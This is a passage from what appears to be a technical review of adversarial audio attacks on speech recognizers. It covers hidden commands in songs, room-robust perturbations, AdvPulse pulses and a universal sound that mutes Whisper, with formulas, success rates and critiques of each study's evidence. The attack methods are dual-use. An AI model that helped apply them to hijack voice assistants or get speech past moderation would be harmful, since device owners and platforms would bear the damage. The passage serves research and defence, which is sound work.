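The gradient runs back from Whisper through the vocoder to $\delta$, the change made to the features. Additional terms in the loss discourage jitter and high-frequency artifacts. Because the vocoder regenerates the entire recording, there is no separate layer of faint noise for a defence to remove. The size of $\delta$ alone doesn't show how noticeable the change is, since the limit applies to the features and not to the sound. Error rates stayed between 67% and 71% on the adversarially trained models.

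The measured strength of a white-box attack also depends on how thoroughly the researchers optimized it. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) attacked Wav2Vec 2.0, a recognizer from 2020, at 20 dB SNR. Their method used only the opening seconds of speech, and they included projected gradient descent with access to the full recording as an upper bound. Their method outperformed it, with word error rates of up to 35.6%. An attacker who knows more should be able to do at least as well, so this suggests the baseline was far from the best possible attack.

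*Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks* (Bhattacharya, Krishnamurthy and Rattani, 2026) describes a generator that produces an attack in a single pass by altering the compressed representation inside an audio codec, software that shrinks sound files. Against a model that recognizes 35 spoken command words, the generator achieved the chosen wrong word in 78% of cases and took 7 milliseconds per clip. Carlini and Wagner's method achieved 66% in 13 seconds, but the team stopped it after 50 steps, where Carlini and Wagner had allowed up to 5,000. The generator is much faster, but the difference in success rates is weak evidence of what an attacker who ran more steps could do. Choosing one word from a list of 35 is also much easier than making a recognizer write an arbitrary sentence.

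## How does an attack survive the trip from loudspeaker to microphone?

A recognizer in a real room never receives exactly the sound the attacker made. If $H$ stands for everything the loudspeaker, the air and the microphone do to a sound, the attacker optimized $x+\delta$ but the recognizer receives $H(x+\delta)$. Carlini and Wagner's examples stopped working when a loudspeaker played them, and Qin and colleagues had to build echoes into the search before theirs survived even a simulated room. *Metamorph* (Chen, Shangguan and colleagues, 2020), a paper on attacking DeepSpeech over the air, gives an example using a clip of the spoken words "this is for you". DeepSpeech transcribed the altered file as "power off", but when the clip was played over the air, it transcribed "this is fo youd".

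### What the trip does to a sound

Loudspeakers and microphones pass some frequencies more strongly than others. To isolate this effect, Chen and colleagues worked in an anechoic chamber, a room whose lining absorbs echoes. They used four phones to record a high-quality loudspeaker from half a metre away. The loudspeaker's response was nearly even, so most of the unevenness came from the phones. The phones' response curves had a similar shape, probably because manufacturers tune microphones for speech, but differed in detail. Between 2 and 4 kHz, the response varied by 6 dB on an iPhone 8 (a factor of two in amplitude) and by 3 dB on a Samsung S7 (a factor of about 1.4).

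The team then played Carlini and Wagner's examples in the chamber. Every transcript from every phone contained wrong characters, although some of the hidden characters were transcribed correctly. The chamber had no echoes or noise, so the unevenness of ordinary phone hardware was enough to spoil examples that worked as files.

Outside such a chamber, the microphone also picks up echoes from walls and furniture. Sound travels about 343 metres a second, so an echo that travels 1.7 metres farther than the direct sound arrives about 5 milliseconds later. A 100 Hz tone takes 10 milliseconds to complete a cycle, so its echo arrives half a cycle behind. The echo's peaks then line up with the direct sound's troughs, and the two cancel. At 200 Hz the echo is a full cycle behind and reinforces the direct sound. At 300 Hz it is one and a half cycles behind and cancels the direct sound again, as it does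 at 500 Hz and all higher odd multiples of 100 Hz.

If the echo has $a$ times the amplitude of the direct sound and arrives $\tau$ seconds later, the room multiplies the amplitude at frequency $f$ by

$$|H(f)| = \sqrt{1 + a^2 + 2a\cos(2\pi f\tau)}$$

Suppose an echo has 0.8 times the direct sound's amplitude and arrives out of phase with it at 100 Hz but in phase at 200 Hz. The combined amplitude is then 0.2 times that of the direct sound at 100 Hz and 1.8 times at 200 Hz. A perturbation with equal strength at those two frequencies would reach the microphone nine times as strong at 200 Hz as at 100 Hz.

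The pattern also changes when anything in the room moves. At 3,000 Hz, well inside the range that matters for speech, a wavelength is about 11 centimetres, so lengthening the echo's path by less than 6 centimetres turns a cancellation into a reinforcement. A real room has many echoes, each with its own delay, so an attacker who hasn't measured the exact spot can't predict which frequencies will cancel.

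Chen and colleagues measured the combined distortion from devices and echoes in an office, a corridor and a home, and found that it depended on distance. At half a metre, the direct sound was much stronger than any reflection, and the three places distorted the sound in similar ways. At 8 metres, which they tried only in the office and the corridor, the reflections were closer in strength to the direct sound, and the two places distorted it differently. Carlini and Wagner's examples never worked at 8 metres. Losing volume over distance mattered much less, because DeepSpeech evens out the volume when it computes its features. Chen's team made clips louder and quieter and got the same transcript each time.

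Background noise is the third problem. To study it alone, the team skipped the loudspeaker and digitally mixed recorded voices, music and engine noise into adversarial examples. DeepSpeech transcribed nearly all the hidden characters correctly as long as the example was more than 26 dB louder than the noise. When the noise was other people's voices, the share of correct characters fell quickly as that margin shrank from 26 to 22 dB. These figures compare the whole clip with the background noise, so they are not the SNR of a perturbation.

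### Optimizing for many rooms at once

An attacker who could measure $H$ between the loudspeaker and the victim's phone could simply include it in the calculation. But that measurement would require control of the phone, so that it could send back what its microphone heard. The usual remedy extends Qin and colleagues' averaging over simulated rooms to recorded rooms, real devices and noise:

$$\min_{\delta} \; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \ell\big(f(h_i * (x+\delta) + w),\, t\big) + c\,\lVert \delta \rVert$$

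Each $h_i$ is a room impulse response, the asterisk stands for convolution, $w$ is random noise and $t$ is the target phrase. An impulse response recorded with real equipment includes the uneven response of the loudspeaker and microphone as well as the room's echoes. The method comes from image research, where attackers averaged over rotations, sizes and brightness levels so that a printed picture would fool a camera.

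Averaging the loss over several rooms makes the attack more reliable but usually louder, because each added room rules out some quiet perturbations that would have worked when fed to the model as a file. If one room cuts 300 Hz to a fifth of its strength and another nearly doubles it, a perturbation that relies on 300 Hz will work in the second room and fail in the first. The failure keeps the average loss high, so the search shifts the perturbation toward frequencies that both rooms let through, or makes it stronger.

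### CommanderSong

In *CommanderSong*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018) attacked Kaldi over the air using a much simpler model of the path from loudspeaker to microphone. They hid commands in songs because people play music everywhere, and radio stations and video sites could carry an altered song to many devices at once. The command doesn't use the song's lyrics, and the team avoided songs whose words resembled the command because a listener might notice. A command lasts only a few seconds, so an attacker can repeat it within a song and needs it to work only once.

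In Kaldi, each speech sound passes through several states, and every state's probability model has a number called a pdf-id (short for probability density function identifier). For each frame, the network assigns a probability to every pdf-id. The vowel at the start of "Echo", for instance, appeared in the team's test as one frame of pdf-id 6383 followed by nine frames of 5760. To hide a command, Yuan and colleagues first ran a clean recording of it through Kaldi and noted the sequence of pdf-ids, $b$. They then looked for a small change to the song that would make Kaldi produce the same sequence:

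$$\min_{\delta} \; \lVert g(x+\delta) - b \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad |\delta| \le l$$

$g$ returns the most likely pdf-id in each frame, the $L_1$ norm sums the absolute differences, and $l$ limits how far any sample of the song may change. As printed, this formula has the same flaw as the word error rate in Houdini, because the most likely pdf-id changes only in jumps. The pdf-ids are also only labels, so 5760 is no closer in sound to 5761 than to 6383. Since the attack worked, the team's program probably adjusted the underlying probabilities instead.

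To alter less of the song, the team shortened the command by removing repeated frames from its sequence. They had observed that people usually need six or more frames to make out a speech sound, but most recognizers need only three or four.

Songs made this way fooled Kaldi as files but typically failed when played through a loudspeaker. To fix this, the team added a noise term $n$ to the search, so that Kaldi had to recognize the command in $x+\delta+n$. They first measured the noise by playing several songs through a loudspeaker in a very quiet room, aligning each recording with its original and subtracting one from the other. An example made with that noise might work only with the same equipment, so they switched to random noise of limited strength. They did not model echoes separately. They also ignored differences in background noise between places, arguing that a restaurant loud enough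 to make the attack fail might also make an ordinary spoken command fail.

More than 200 altered songs, built from 26 originals and 12 commands, all worked when given to Kaldi directly as audio files. The team knew of no commercial device that ran Kaldi, so for the over-the-air test they recorded the sound with an iPhone 6S and passed the recording to Kaldi. They played songs carrying two of the commands through three loudspeakers in a large meeting room, 1.5 metres from the phone.

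| Loudspeaker | Command to make a card payment | Command to phone a number |
|---|---|---|
| Portable speaker | 90% | 96% |
| Laptop | 82% | 60% |
| Broadcast speaker | 72% | 70% |

The paper's headline figure of 96% is the best of these six results, which average 78%. The paper defines its success rate as the share of words that Kaldi got right, not the share of commands. The command to phone a number has twelve words, so a clip that lost one digit on every play would score 92% but always dial the wrong number. The table therefore probably overstates how often a device would have done what the attacker wanted.

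Making the attack work over the air also greatly reduced sound quality. The file versions had an SNR of 14 to 18.6 dB, so the song had 25 to 72 times the power of the perturbation. The over-the-air versions had an SNR of 1.3 to 1.7 dB, so the song had only about one and a half times the perturbation's power.

In an online survey of 204 people, 15% noticed something abnormal in the file versions of soft songs, 28% in the file versions of rock songs, and 65% in the over-the-air versions. Many listeners attributed the noise to the loudspeaker or a poor radio signal. Fewer than 1% thought they heard words other than the lyrics, and nobody could write down any word of a command.

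The song does more than cover the command. When the team used silence as the carrier, the attack still worked, but the result sounded much like the spoken command. When they played only the perturbation from a successful song, the attack failed. They concluded that sounds already in the song combine with the perturbation to form the command, which would explain why some songs need less alteration than others.

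The attack transferred inconsistently to other recognizers. The team tried three short phrases on two products of iFlytek, a Chinese speech company whose models they couldn't inspect. Both products recognized two of the phrases every time. The third scored 66% as a file on the transcription service and 0% when played through a loudspeaker to the phone app. The app also picked up one phrase from a YouTube video at up to half a metre and from a radio broadcast. None of the songs the team tried fooled DeepSpeech. Three phrases are too few to show how often such an attack would transfer. *Devil's Whisper* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) describes later work by several of the same researchers directly on commercial devices.

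Training on random noise seems to have made the songs robust mainly to noise. Yuan and colleagues tested a defence that added fresh noise to the input before recognition. At 15 dB this almost always defeated the file versions, but the over-the-air versions still worked well. Downsampling the input to 70% of its original rate cut the attack's success to 0% for the file versions and 8% for the over-the-air versions, while Kaldi still recognized 91% of ordinary input.

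### Yakura and Sakuma's robust examples

DeepSpeech was a harder target because it uses a recurrent network, in which the output at each moment depends on what came before, and CommanderSong's method did not apply to it. Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, started from Carlini and Wagner's attack and built three parts of the playback process into the search:

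$$\min_{\delta} \; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \mathcal{H},\, w \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)} \Big[\, \ell\big(f(h * (x + B(\delta)) + w),\, t\big) + c\,\lVert \delta \rVert \,\Big]$$

The band-pass filter $B$ keeps the perturbation within the middle frequencies that loudspeakers and microphones carry with little distortion, so the search doesn't put part of the attack at frequencies the equipment would remove. The set $\mathcal{H}$ contains 615 impulse responses that other researchers had recorded, mostly to study echo removal in speech, and each step of the search uses a random sample of them. The noise $w$ represents hiss from the equipment and the room. Real equipment adds noise both before and after the echoes, but Yakura and Sakuma added it only after them because this made the search easier and the resulting attacks were robust enough.

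Yakura and Sakuma hid three short phrases in four-second clips of a Bach cello suite and a pop song by Owl City. In a meeting room, they played the clips through a loudspeaker about half a metre from a microphone, and also broadcast them by FM radio to a portable receiver. An attack succeeded only if DeepSpeech's transcript of the recording matched the hidden phrase exactly. For each pairing of clip and phrase, the table gives the highest signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) at which all ten plays succeeded by both routes, and the highest at which at least half did.

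| Clip | Hidden phrase | SNR for 100% success | SNR for at least 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bach | "hello world" | 9.3 dB | 11.9 dB |
| Bach | "open the door" | 5.3 dB | 6.6 dB |
| Bach | "ok google" | 0.2 dB | 4.2 dB |
| Owl City | "hello world" | 11.8 dB | 12.2 dB |
| Owl City | "open the door" | 13.4 dB | 14.6 dB |
| Owl City | "ok google" | 2.6 dB | 8.7 dB |

At 0.2 dB, the perturbation is almost as powerful as the music, while at 13.4 dB the music is about 22 times as powerful as the perturbation. The song with singing needed less alteration than the cello in every row, which fits CommanderSong's idea that voices in the carrier help form the hidden phrase. Yakura and Sakuma note that CommanderSong's over-the-air clips all had SNRs below 2 dB. That comparison unfairly favors the newer attack, however, because its phrases were two or three words long and the microphone was a third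 as far away.

The 100% success rates are subject to a selection effect. For each pairing of clip and phrase, the researchers played 500 successive versions from the search ten times each, with pauses in between, and reported the quietest version with a perfect score. Playback alone took more than 18 hours per pairing, not counting the time to make the examples. A version that works nine times in ten has about a 12% chance of succeeding in all of ten plays by loudspeaker and ten by radio. With hundreds of versions to choose from, some of those with perfect scores may well have been less reliable than they looked. If so, the true SNR for near-certain success would be somewhat lower than in the table.

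Yakura and Sakuma also removed parts of their method to see which ones mattered, using the phrase "hello world". None of the three techniques worked alone. The only pair that worked was the filter with the noise, so modelling the echoes with impulse responses was not strictly necessary at half a metre. Without the impulse responses, however, the perturbation had to be more powerful than the music, with a music-to-perturbation ratio of −4.2 dB for Bach and −3.8 dB for Owl City. Adding them raised the ratios to 9.3 and 11.8 dB, which cut the perturbation's power by factors of about 22 and 36.

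For the listening test, 25 people heard each of the six clips that had scored 100%. Between 32% and 56% noticed something abnormal, depending on the clip, and one compared it to a bad Skype connection. Nobody made out the hidden phrase, even after learning that the clip contained a voice. When the researchers offered a list of eight phrases, at most 2 of the 25 chose the right one, fewer than expected from random guessing, and most said they couldn't tell. The results suggest that listeners who noticed a fault did not recognize it as speech, which is a weaker claim than Yakura and Sakuma's description of the clips as "almost unnoticeable".

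### Metamorph and the range of a whole room

*Metamorph* extended the range from half a metre to several metres. Its first phase uses the same averaging, with 370 impulse responses from four public collections. The recordings came from places such as lecture rooms, stairways and a church, at distances of up to 3 metres, and none came from the building where the team later ran its tests. Examples from this phase worked at up to a metre. At 2 metres, DeepSpeech transcribed the whole target phrase only about 60% of the time, although it still got most of the characters right. If each of the nine characters in "power off" independently has a 90% chance of being transcribed correctly, the whole phrase comes out right only 39% of the time.

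Chen and colleagues blamed overfitting, in which the perturbation learns the quirks of the 370 recordings and not what rooms have in common. Before transmission, DeepSpeech might give a hidden character a probability of 0.9, and after transmission only 0.1. The second phase tries to clean such quirks out of the perturbation. The team sorted the recordings into 21 groups by distance, room and device and trained a second network, called a discriminator, to tell from the sound's features which group a clip had passed through. The search then minimizes

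$$L = L_{ctc} + \gamma L_{of} - \beta L_d$$

where $L_{ctc}$ is the average CTC loss for the target phrase over all the recordings, $L_d$ is the discriminator's loss, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are weights. Because of the minus sign, the total falls when the discriminator does badly. The search therefore favours perturbations whose features give away little about the room or the phone, and these should carry over better to a place that the attacker has never measured. The remaining term, $L_{of}$, compares DeepSpeech's output with and without some added noise and penalizes large differences, which discourages characters that survive only under perfect conditions. Making a six-second clip took five to seven hours on one graphics card.

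This version worked at long range but was noisy, so the team made a better-sounding one by adding a penalty that pushes the perturbation toward a familiar sound, such as soft music, birdsong or traffic, which they call "acoustic graffiti". They also shrank small changes toward zero and dropped them, so the perturbation altered fewer samples of the original clip. The table shows how often DeepSpeech transcribed the whole phrase when nothing stood between the loudspeaker and the phone.

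| Distance | First phase only | Long-range version | Better-sounding version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 m | about 60% | 100% | over 90% |
| 3 m | 0% | 100% | over 90% |
| 5 m | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 8 m | 0% | 50% | 5% |

The paper's headline result is that the long-range version succeeded 90% of the time at 6 metres. The tests used 20 examples, 9 in music and 11 in speech, and each was played 100 times at every location, far more plays than in the earlier studies. But all the tests took place in one office building with one high-quality loudspeaker. The phones only recorded the audio, and DeepSpeech transcribed it, so the result concerns an open recognizer whose weights the attacker has.

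The long-range version did less well when the phone was out of sight. The team tested it with the loudspeaker at 20 spots, facing a wall or a wooden partition. *Room-Scale Over-the-Air Audio Adversarial Examples*, the poster version by Chen, Shangguan and colleagues, reports the usual figure, an average success rate of 85.5%, but this covers only 11 of the 20 spots. The other nine had lower rates, and in one corner, where walls, tables and monitors produced strong echoes, fewer than half the characters came through. If the attack had never worked at those nine spots, the average over all 20 would have been 47%. The true average must be higher, because the floor plan shows no spot with complete failure. The better-sounding version did so poorly in these positions that the team advises against using it there.

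The attack also assumes a fairly quiet place. The loudspeaker played at 75 dB SPL (sound pressure level, the usual scale for loudness in a room) against background noise of 35 to 50 dB. Chen and colleagues put ordinary conversation at 40 to 50 dB, so the attack audio was much louder than people talking. The long-range version kept a high success rate at all these noise levels, but the better-sounding version fell to 85% at 45 dB of noise and about 60% at 50 dB. In a room at 35 dB, lowering the loudspeaker to 55 dB reduced the two versions' success rates to 90% and about 82%, and both did badly with the loudspeaker at 45 dB. Chen and colleagues reply that an attacker can choose a quiet moment when the owner has left the device unattended. But an attacker has less need to hide the command when nobody is in the room, so the attack matters most when people are present but not talking much.

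The attack also worked less well on cheaper hardware. It succeeded around 100% of the time on the iPhone and Samsung phones, but on the cheapest phone, a Google Nexus, the better-sounding version succeeded only 50% of the time at 3 metres and the long-range version 65% of the time at 5 metres. Carrying the phone toward or away from the loudspeaker at up to 1.5 metres a second, a brisk walk, had little effect on the long-range version, which worked almost every time.

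When fifty volunteers heard an original followed by its altered version, they noticed a difference in 88 to 98% of cases, depending on the version and on whether the carrier was music or speech. The paper's figure of "up to 99.5%" imperceptibility is the share of those clips in which they heard no change in the words. Most blamed the noise on a cheap speaker or a poor recording. Later they heard clips one at a time and judged whether each was an original. They accepted as original 89% of the real originals, 42% of the better-sounding clips made from music, and only 20% of the long-range clips made from speech. The long-range version was therefore easy to hear as altered, at least for people who knew that some of the clips were.

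A Metamorph perturbation works only on the clip it was computed for, so an attacker can't add it to whatever a user happens to say, as they can with AdvPulse's short sounds.

### Playback tests from 2026

Over-the-air attacks are still possible against newer recognizers, but getting an exact sentence through is slow and unreliable. Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, attacked wav2vec 2.0 with full access to its weights. The search used more than 700 simulated rooms at every step. Each was a box containing a smaller box for a sofa and a cloth wall for a curtain, and the positions of the walls, loudspeaker and microphone varied. A filter imitated the limits of the loudspeaker and microphone. The recognizer cuts a recording into windows, and the attacker doesn't know where the cuts will fall, so the search added random stretches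 of silence at both ends of the clip to make the attack less sensitive to timing. It also included a masking penalty like Qin and colleagues'.

Protopopov played each clip ten times through a small portable speaker, recorded it with a laptop's built-in microphone, and counted a playback as a success only if the transcript matched the attacker's phrase exactly. The word error rate in the table is also measured against that phrase.

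| What the search included | Exact transcripts in 10 plays | Word error rate | Time to generate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything except masking | 0 | 44% | 1.0 hour |
| Everything | 4 | 9% | 11.5 hours |
| Everything except the device filter | 2 | 20% | 8.2 hours |
| Everything except the simulated rooms | 0 | 87% | 1.1 hours |
| Everything except the time shifts | 1 | 24% | 5.0 hours |

Leaving out the rooms reduced the number of successes by far the most, as expected from the physics of echoes. Each row comes from a single clip, so the differences among 4, 2 and 1 successes are too small to rank the other steps.

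Masking improved the attack, which surprised Protopopov because a quieter perturbation ought to be more fragile. The longer search may explain the improvement. The program began without masking and increased the masking penalty slightly each time the attack worked in all the simulated rooms, so the masked clip went through many more steps than the unmasked one. A fair test would run the unmasked search for the same 11.5 hours. Stronger masking needed so many more steps that Protopopov stopped after about two days of computing, and listeners could still hear the perturbation as noise.

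Attacks that only ruin a transcript did much better. Liao and colleagues tested their vocoder attack over the air with 100 English sentences from three speakers. They played the altered sentences through a loudspeaker, recorded them with smartphones and ran the recordings through a speech recognizer. The word error rate was 78.23%, compared with 7.45% for the unaltered sentences played through the same equipment, so the equipment and the room account for little of the damage.

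Playback seems to have barely weakened this attack. The team's altered clips had produced a word error rate of about 75% when given as files to Whisper-small, the model on which they built the attack, although that test used different speech. The attack probably survives because the altered sound has the structure of ordinary speech, which recorders and rooms distort but don't destroy. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* offers a similar explanation for speaker recognition. Finely optimized perturbations often lose their effect in realistic conditions, even when the optimization includes room impulse responses, while deepfake voices hold up better because the features that identify the speaker survive playback.

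People still understood the altered speech. Ten volunteers who transcribed the clips had a word error rate of 5.47%, and they heard no difference from the original in 86% of the pairs they compared. Each clip took about 10 seconds to generate, compared with hours for Metamorph's or Protopopov's. However, the attacker cannot choose which wrong transcript the system produces.

Liao and colleagues call their playback test preliminary. They ran it indoors at a fixed volume with the phone facing the loudspeaker, and they leave other distances, rooms, volumes and noise levels to future work. They don't name the recognizer that transcribed the recordings. If it was Whisper-small, the attacker had built the clips using the same model that transcribed them, and the result would be little evidence of whether the attack works on a recognizer whose weights the attacker doesn't have.

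## Can an attack change live speech it has not heard?

CommanderSong and Metamorph play finished recordings, in which the attacker has already mixed the carrier and the perturbation. The task changes when a person is talking to a device and the attacker plays a second sound at the same time. The two sounds add up in the air, and the microphone receives (leaving out echoes and noise)

$$y(t) = x(t) + \delta(t - \tau)$$

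where $x$ is the person's voice, $\delta$ is the attacker's sound, and $\tau$ is the delay between the start of the speech and the start of that sound. The attacker knows neither what the person will say nor when they will start. Perturbations like Carlini and Wagner's depend on both. They contain a separate value for every sample of one particular clip, so playing one even a tenth of a second late would put every value in the wrong place.

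A universal perturbation works on many recordings, so an attacker doesn't need to know the words in advance, but may still need to align it with the speech. *Real-Time, Universal, and Robust Adversarial Attacks Against Speaker Recognition Systems* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes one that made a speaker recognizer name a person of the attacker's choice, whoever was talking. It succeeded over 90% of the time on recordings of 109 English speakers, with playback modeled using estimated room impulse responses. According to a later paper by several of the same researchers, the perturbation was a repeated noise pattern, cropped to the length of each clip and mixed with it before the test, so the two sounds were always aligned and never combined in the air.

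Computing a new perturbation quickly doesn't solve the problem either. Bhattacharya and colleagues consider their generator, which takes 7 milliseconds, well suited to attacking live audio, but they tested it on files. It needs the clip as input, and by the time a person has finished a sentence, the device's microphone has already picked it up.

### How AdvPulse works

*AdvPulse* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tackles both problems with a half-second sound that a loudspeaker can play while the victim is speaking. It assumes full access to the model's weights and attacks two systems. One is x-vectors, a neural speaker recognizer set up with ten enrolled speakers. The other is a small network that sorts one-second recordings into ten commands, such as "yes", "stop" and "left".

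In a first test on x-vectors, changing about 0.16 seconds of a recording made the system name the wrong speaker, whether the change fell on speech or on a pause between words. Such a short change can work because x-vectors pools features from each short stretch of sound into one summary of the whole clip, then identifies the speaker from that summary.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why the pulse's position matters so little. Suppose a clip has ten frames, each scoring 1 point higher for Alice than for Bob, and the system averages them. If a pulse changes that difference to −4 in any three frames, the average difference becomes (7 − 12) / 10 = −0.5, and the system identifies the speaker as Bob.

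To handle the unknown timing, Li and colleagues drew random delays during the search, so that the pulse had to work wherever it fell within the clip. To handle the unknown words, they trained it on many recordings, about 37 of a given speaker or 80 of a given command. They also penalized any difference between the pulse and a snippet of birdsong, which they chose because it resembles a phone notification, a sound people would expect to hear.

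The last step prepares the pulse for playback, much as Yakura and Sakuma did for their music clips. A filter keeps it between 50 Hz and 8 kHz, and the search draws on 218 measured room impulse responses and 92 recordings of background noise. Together, these steps give

$$\min_{\delta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\tau,h,w} \Big[\, \ell\big(f(x + h * B(\delta_\tau) + w),\, t\big) + \alpha \lVert \delta \rVert + \gamma \lVert \delta - s \rVert \,\Big]$$

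Here $\delta_\tau$ is the pulse delayed by $\tau$, $B$ is the filter, $h$ is a room's echoes, $w$ is the noise, $s$ is the birdsong and $t$ is the speaker or command the attacker wants. The weights $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ set how much quietness and resemblance to birdsong count. The echoes act only on the pulse, since the voice comes from elsewhere in the room. In Yakura and Sakuma's formula, they act on the music and the perturbation together, because both come from one loudspeaker.

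### What the pulse still requires the attacker to know

The experiments by Li and colleagues don't fully support their description of the pulse as working on arbitrary speech. They made a separate pulse for each pairing of true and target class, 90 for each system. A pulse that turns "stop" into "on" works on recordings of "stop" that the attacker has never heard, but the attacker still has to expect the victim to say "stop". To attack the speaker recognizer, the attacker needs recordings of the person who will speak, which are easy to get when the attacker is disguising their own voice.

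The attack also still depends partly on timing. In training, the whole pulse always fell inside the clip, so for a one-second command, a half-second pulse must start during the first half-second. If the attacker plays a chirp every five seconds without knowing when the victim will speak, it falls entirely inside a given command only about one time in ten. A pulse that overlaps the edge of the clip might still work, but the attack was not trained for that. Li and colleagues suggest embedding the pulse in periodic or continuous sounds, such as music or an air conditioner, which would improve the odds.

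They tested each pulse on files at every possible delay, in one-millisecond steps. The average success rate was 96.9% against the speaker recognizer and 96.8% against the command classifier. The tests covered more than two million mixtures of speech and pulse, but that works out to only 10 held-out recordings per speaker and 20 per command, each mixed at hundreds of delays. The result is therefore strong evidence that the pulses work regardless of timing, but weaker evidence that they work across a variety of voices.

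Their SNRs, unlike those in the earlier sections, compare the birdsong with the changes made to it and leave out the person's speech. For the over-the-air pulses, the ratios averaged 4.7 dB against the speaker recognizer and 6.0 dB against the command classifier, so the birdsong had about three times the power of the changes in the first case and four times in the second. Li and colleagues cite these ratios, along with spectrograms, which show how a sound's energy is spread over frequency and time, as evidence that the pulse is inconspicuous. They report no listening test.

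### AdvPulse in an office, an apartment and a car

In the main over-the-air tests, a participant held a loudspeaker that played recorded speech, while a second loudspeaker played the pulse at varying, uncontrolled delays. Indoors, the pulse was 50 to 55 dB SPL, about as loud as a phone notification, and the speech was about 60 dB. In the car tests, a Honda Civic's built-in speakers played the pulse at 55 to 60 dB. The table gives the number of successful plays.

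| Place | Distance to microphone (pulse / voice) | Background noise | Speaker recognizer | Command classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office, first layout | 2.7 m / 2.6 m | 41.0 dB | 186 of 225 (82.7%) | 205 of 225 (91.1%) |
| Office, second layout | 2.6 m / 3.0 m | 41.0 dB | 208 of 225 (92.4%) | 207 of 225 (92.0%) |
| Apartment bedroom | 2.7 m / 1.6 m | 38.8 dB | 209 of 225 (92.9%) | 195 of 225 (86.7%) |
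| Car, engine off | not stated | 35.9 dB | 48 of 50 (96%) | 50 of 50 (100%) |
| Car, idling | not stated | 42.8 dB | 48 of 50 (96%) | 49 of 50 (98%) |
| Car, driving at 30–40 mph | not stated | 64.7 dB | 37 of 50 (74%) | 39 of 50 (78%) |

Adding up the rows gives the paper's overall success rates, 89.2% for the speaker recognizer and 90.3% for the command classifier, each from 825 plays. The 76.0% for vehicles in the abstract is the average for the moving car alone, and the attack almost always worked in a parked car.

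These 825 plays used few distinct recordings. Each indoor row has 15 speech clips played 15 times each, and each car row has 5 clips played 10 times each. Each row covers only 5 of the 90 pairings of true and target class. If one pulse were weak, all its plays would tend to fail together, so a difference such as the one between the two office layouts (82.7% and 92.4%) may be due more to the chosen pairings than to the room.

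Li and colleagues also tested the command classifier on people speaking live into a Google Pixel phone. Four participants each said three commands ten times while a nearby laptop played the pulse, then repeated them while a loudspeaker one metre away played it instead. The attack failed in only 3 of 240 trials. Without the pulse, the phone recognized over 95% of the commands. They did not run this test on the speaker recognizer because they lacked training recordings of the participants.

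In a separate test with one participant, all 50 trials succeeded with the loudspeaker at 1 metre and at 1.5 metres, but the success rate fell to 62% at 5 metres. At that distance, the pulse reached the phone at 48.4 dB, barely above the room's background noise of about 46 dB. The participant's voice measured 74 to 78 dB. The tests with live speakers come closest to the situation in which the attacker can't control the speech.

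### Why a full transcript is harder to change

A command classifier has to give one of its ten answers. The speaker recognizer in these tests also chose from a closed set, so the pulse only had to make the target score higher than nine other people, without clearing an acceptance threshold. The pulse also covered much of the input, half of each one-second command and more than a quarter of each 1.75-second clip of a speaker.

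A transcription system writes a sequence of words, and each word is largely determined by the sound near it. A pulse at one point can influence later words only through the network's memory. In Li and colleagues' test on DeepSpeech, a pulse that covered only the word "kitchen" turned "kitchen lights off" into "unlock the door". They found that the effect usually faded after two or three words, and they needed two pulses to turn "turn down the heat and start the music" into "unlock the door". They present these as proof-of-concept examples, give no success rate, and leave making the attack independent of timing to future work.

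In *Towards targeted audio-agnostic adversarial attacks to end-to-end ASR models*, Cao, Han and colleagues (2021) looked for universal perturbations that make a transcription system write a chosen sentence whatever the person says. Some worked on utterances they had not used in the search, but the results depended heavily on the type of recognizer. LAS (Listen, Attend and Spell), which like Lingvo encodes the whole recording before writing the text, was the easiest to fool. RNN-T, which writes text as the sound arrives, resisted perturbations added to long utterances, but placing the perturbation before the speech worked for utterances of any length. CTC models, which include DeepSpeech, withstood universal perturbations of a fixed length.

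One likely reason for these differences is that a CTC model produces an output for every frame, so the attacker has to suppress the real words throughout the recording. LAS uses attention to select parts of the recording, so a perturbation that shifts its attention to the wrong part can affect the whole sentence. The abstract does not mention playback through a loudspeaker.

### One sound that silences Whisper

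Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, searched for a single sound that makes Whisper write its end marker immediately, whatever speech follows. If $a$ is the sound, $x_j$ is one of the training recordings and $a \oplus x_j$ is the sound followed by the recording, they solved

$$\max_{a} \; \prod_j \Pr\big(\text{first output is the end marker} \mid a \oplus x_j\big) \quad \text{such that} \quad \lVert a \rVert_\infty \le 0.02$$

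The sound lasts 0.64 seconds, and its amplitude is limited to 2% of the largest amplitude the file can hold. Raina and colleagues expect it to sound like static.

They computed one such sound for each of eight Whisper models, from tiny to medium, and tested it on LibriSpeech recordings that they had not used in the search. Each sound silenced between 97.8% and 99.7% of the clips, depending on the model. A random sound of the same length silenced none. Most of the clips that were not silenced were long. For the multilingual medium model, the failures typically had transcripts of about 43 words, compared with 17 for the successes. Even in these failures, the model left out much of the speech.

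The sounds also worked on other collections of English speech, including TED talks and BBC broadcasts, where they silenced every model on more than 90% of clips. They worked less well when Whisper was translating. The sound for the multilingual medium model, computed for transcription, silenced it on only 10.5% of French clips. A sound made for one Whisper model was unlikely to silence another unless the attacker had included both in the search.

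Putting the sound first avoids having to align it with the words, but in these tests it always came at the very start of the file. Someone who uploads a recording can easily arrange this, for example to get hateful speech past an automatic moderator or to keep a private conversation from being transcribed. Someone trying to silence another person's voice assistant would have to play the sound after the device starts recording and before the person speaks. Raina and colleagues tested files without playing the sound through the air, and they leave the effects of background noise and distance to future work.

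Raina (2024), in *Controlling Whisper*, used the same method to find a short sound that makes Whisper translate speech into English when the user has set it to transcribe. The attacker adds this sound to the start of the audio and does not need access to the setting. The abstract again describes no test with a loudspeaker.

### Universal attacks on audio language models

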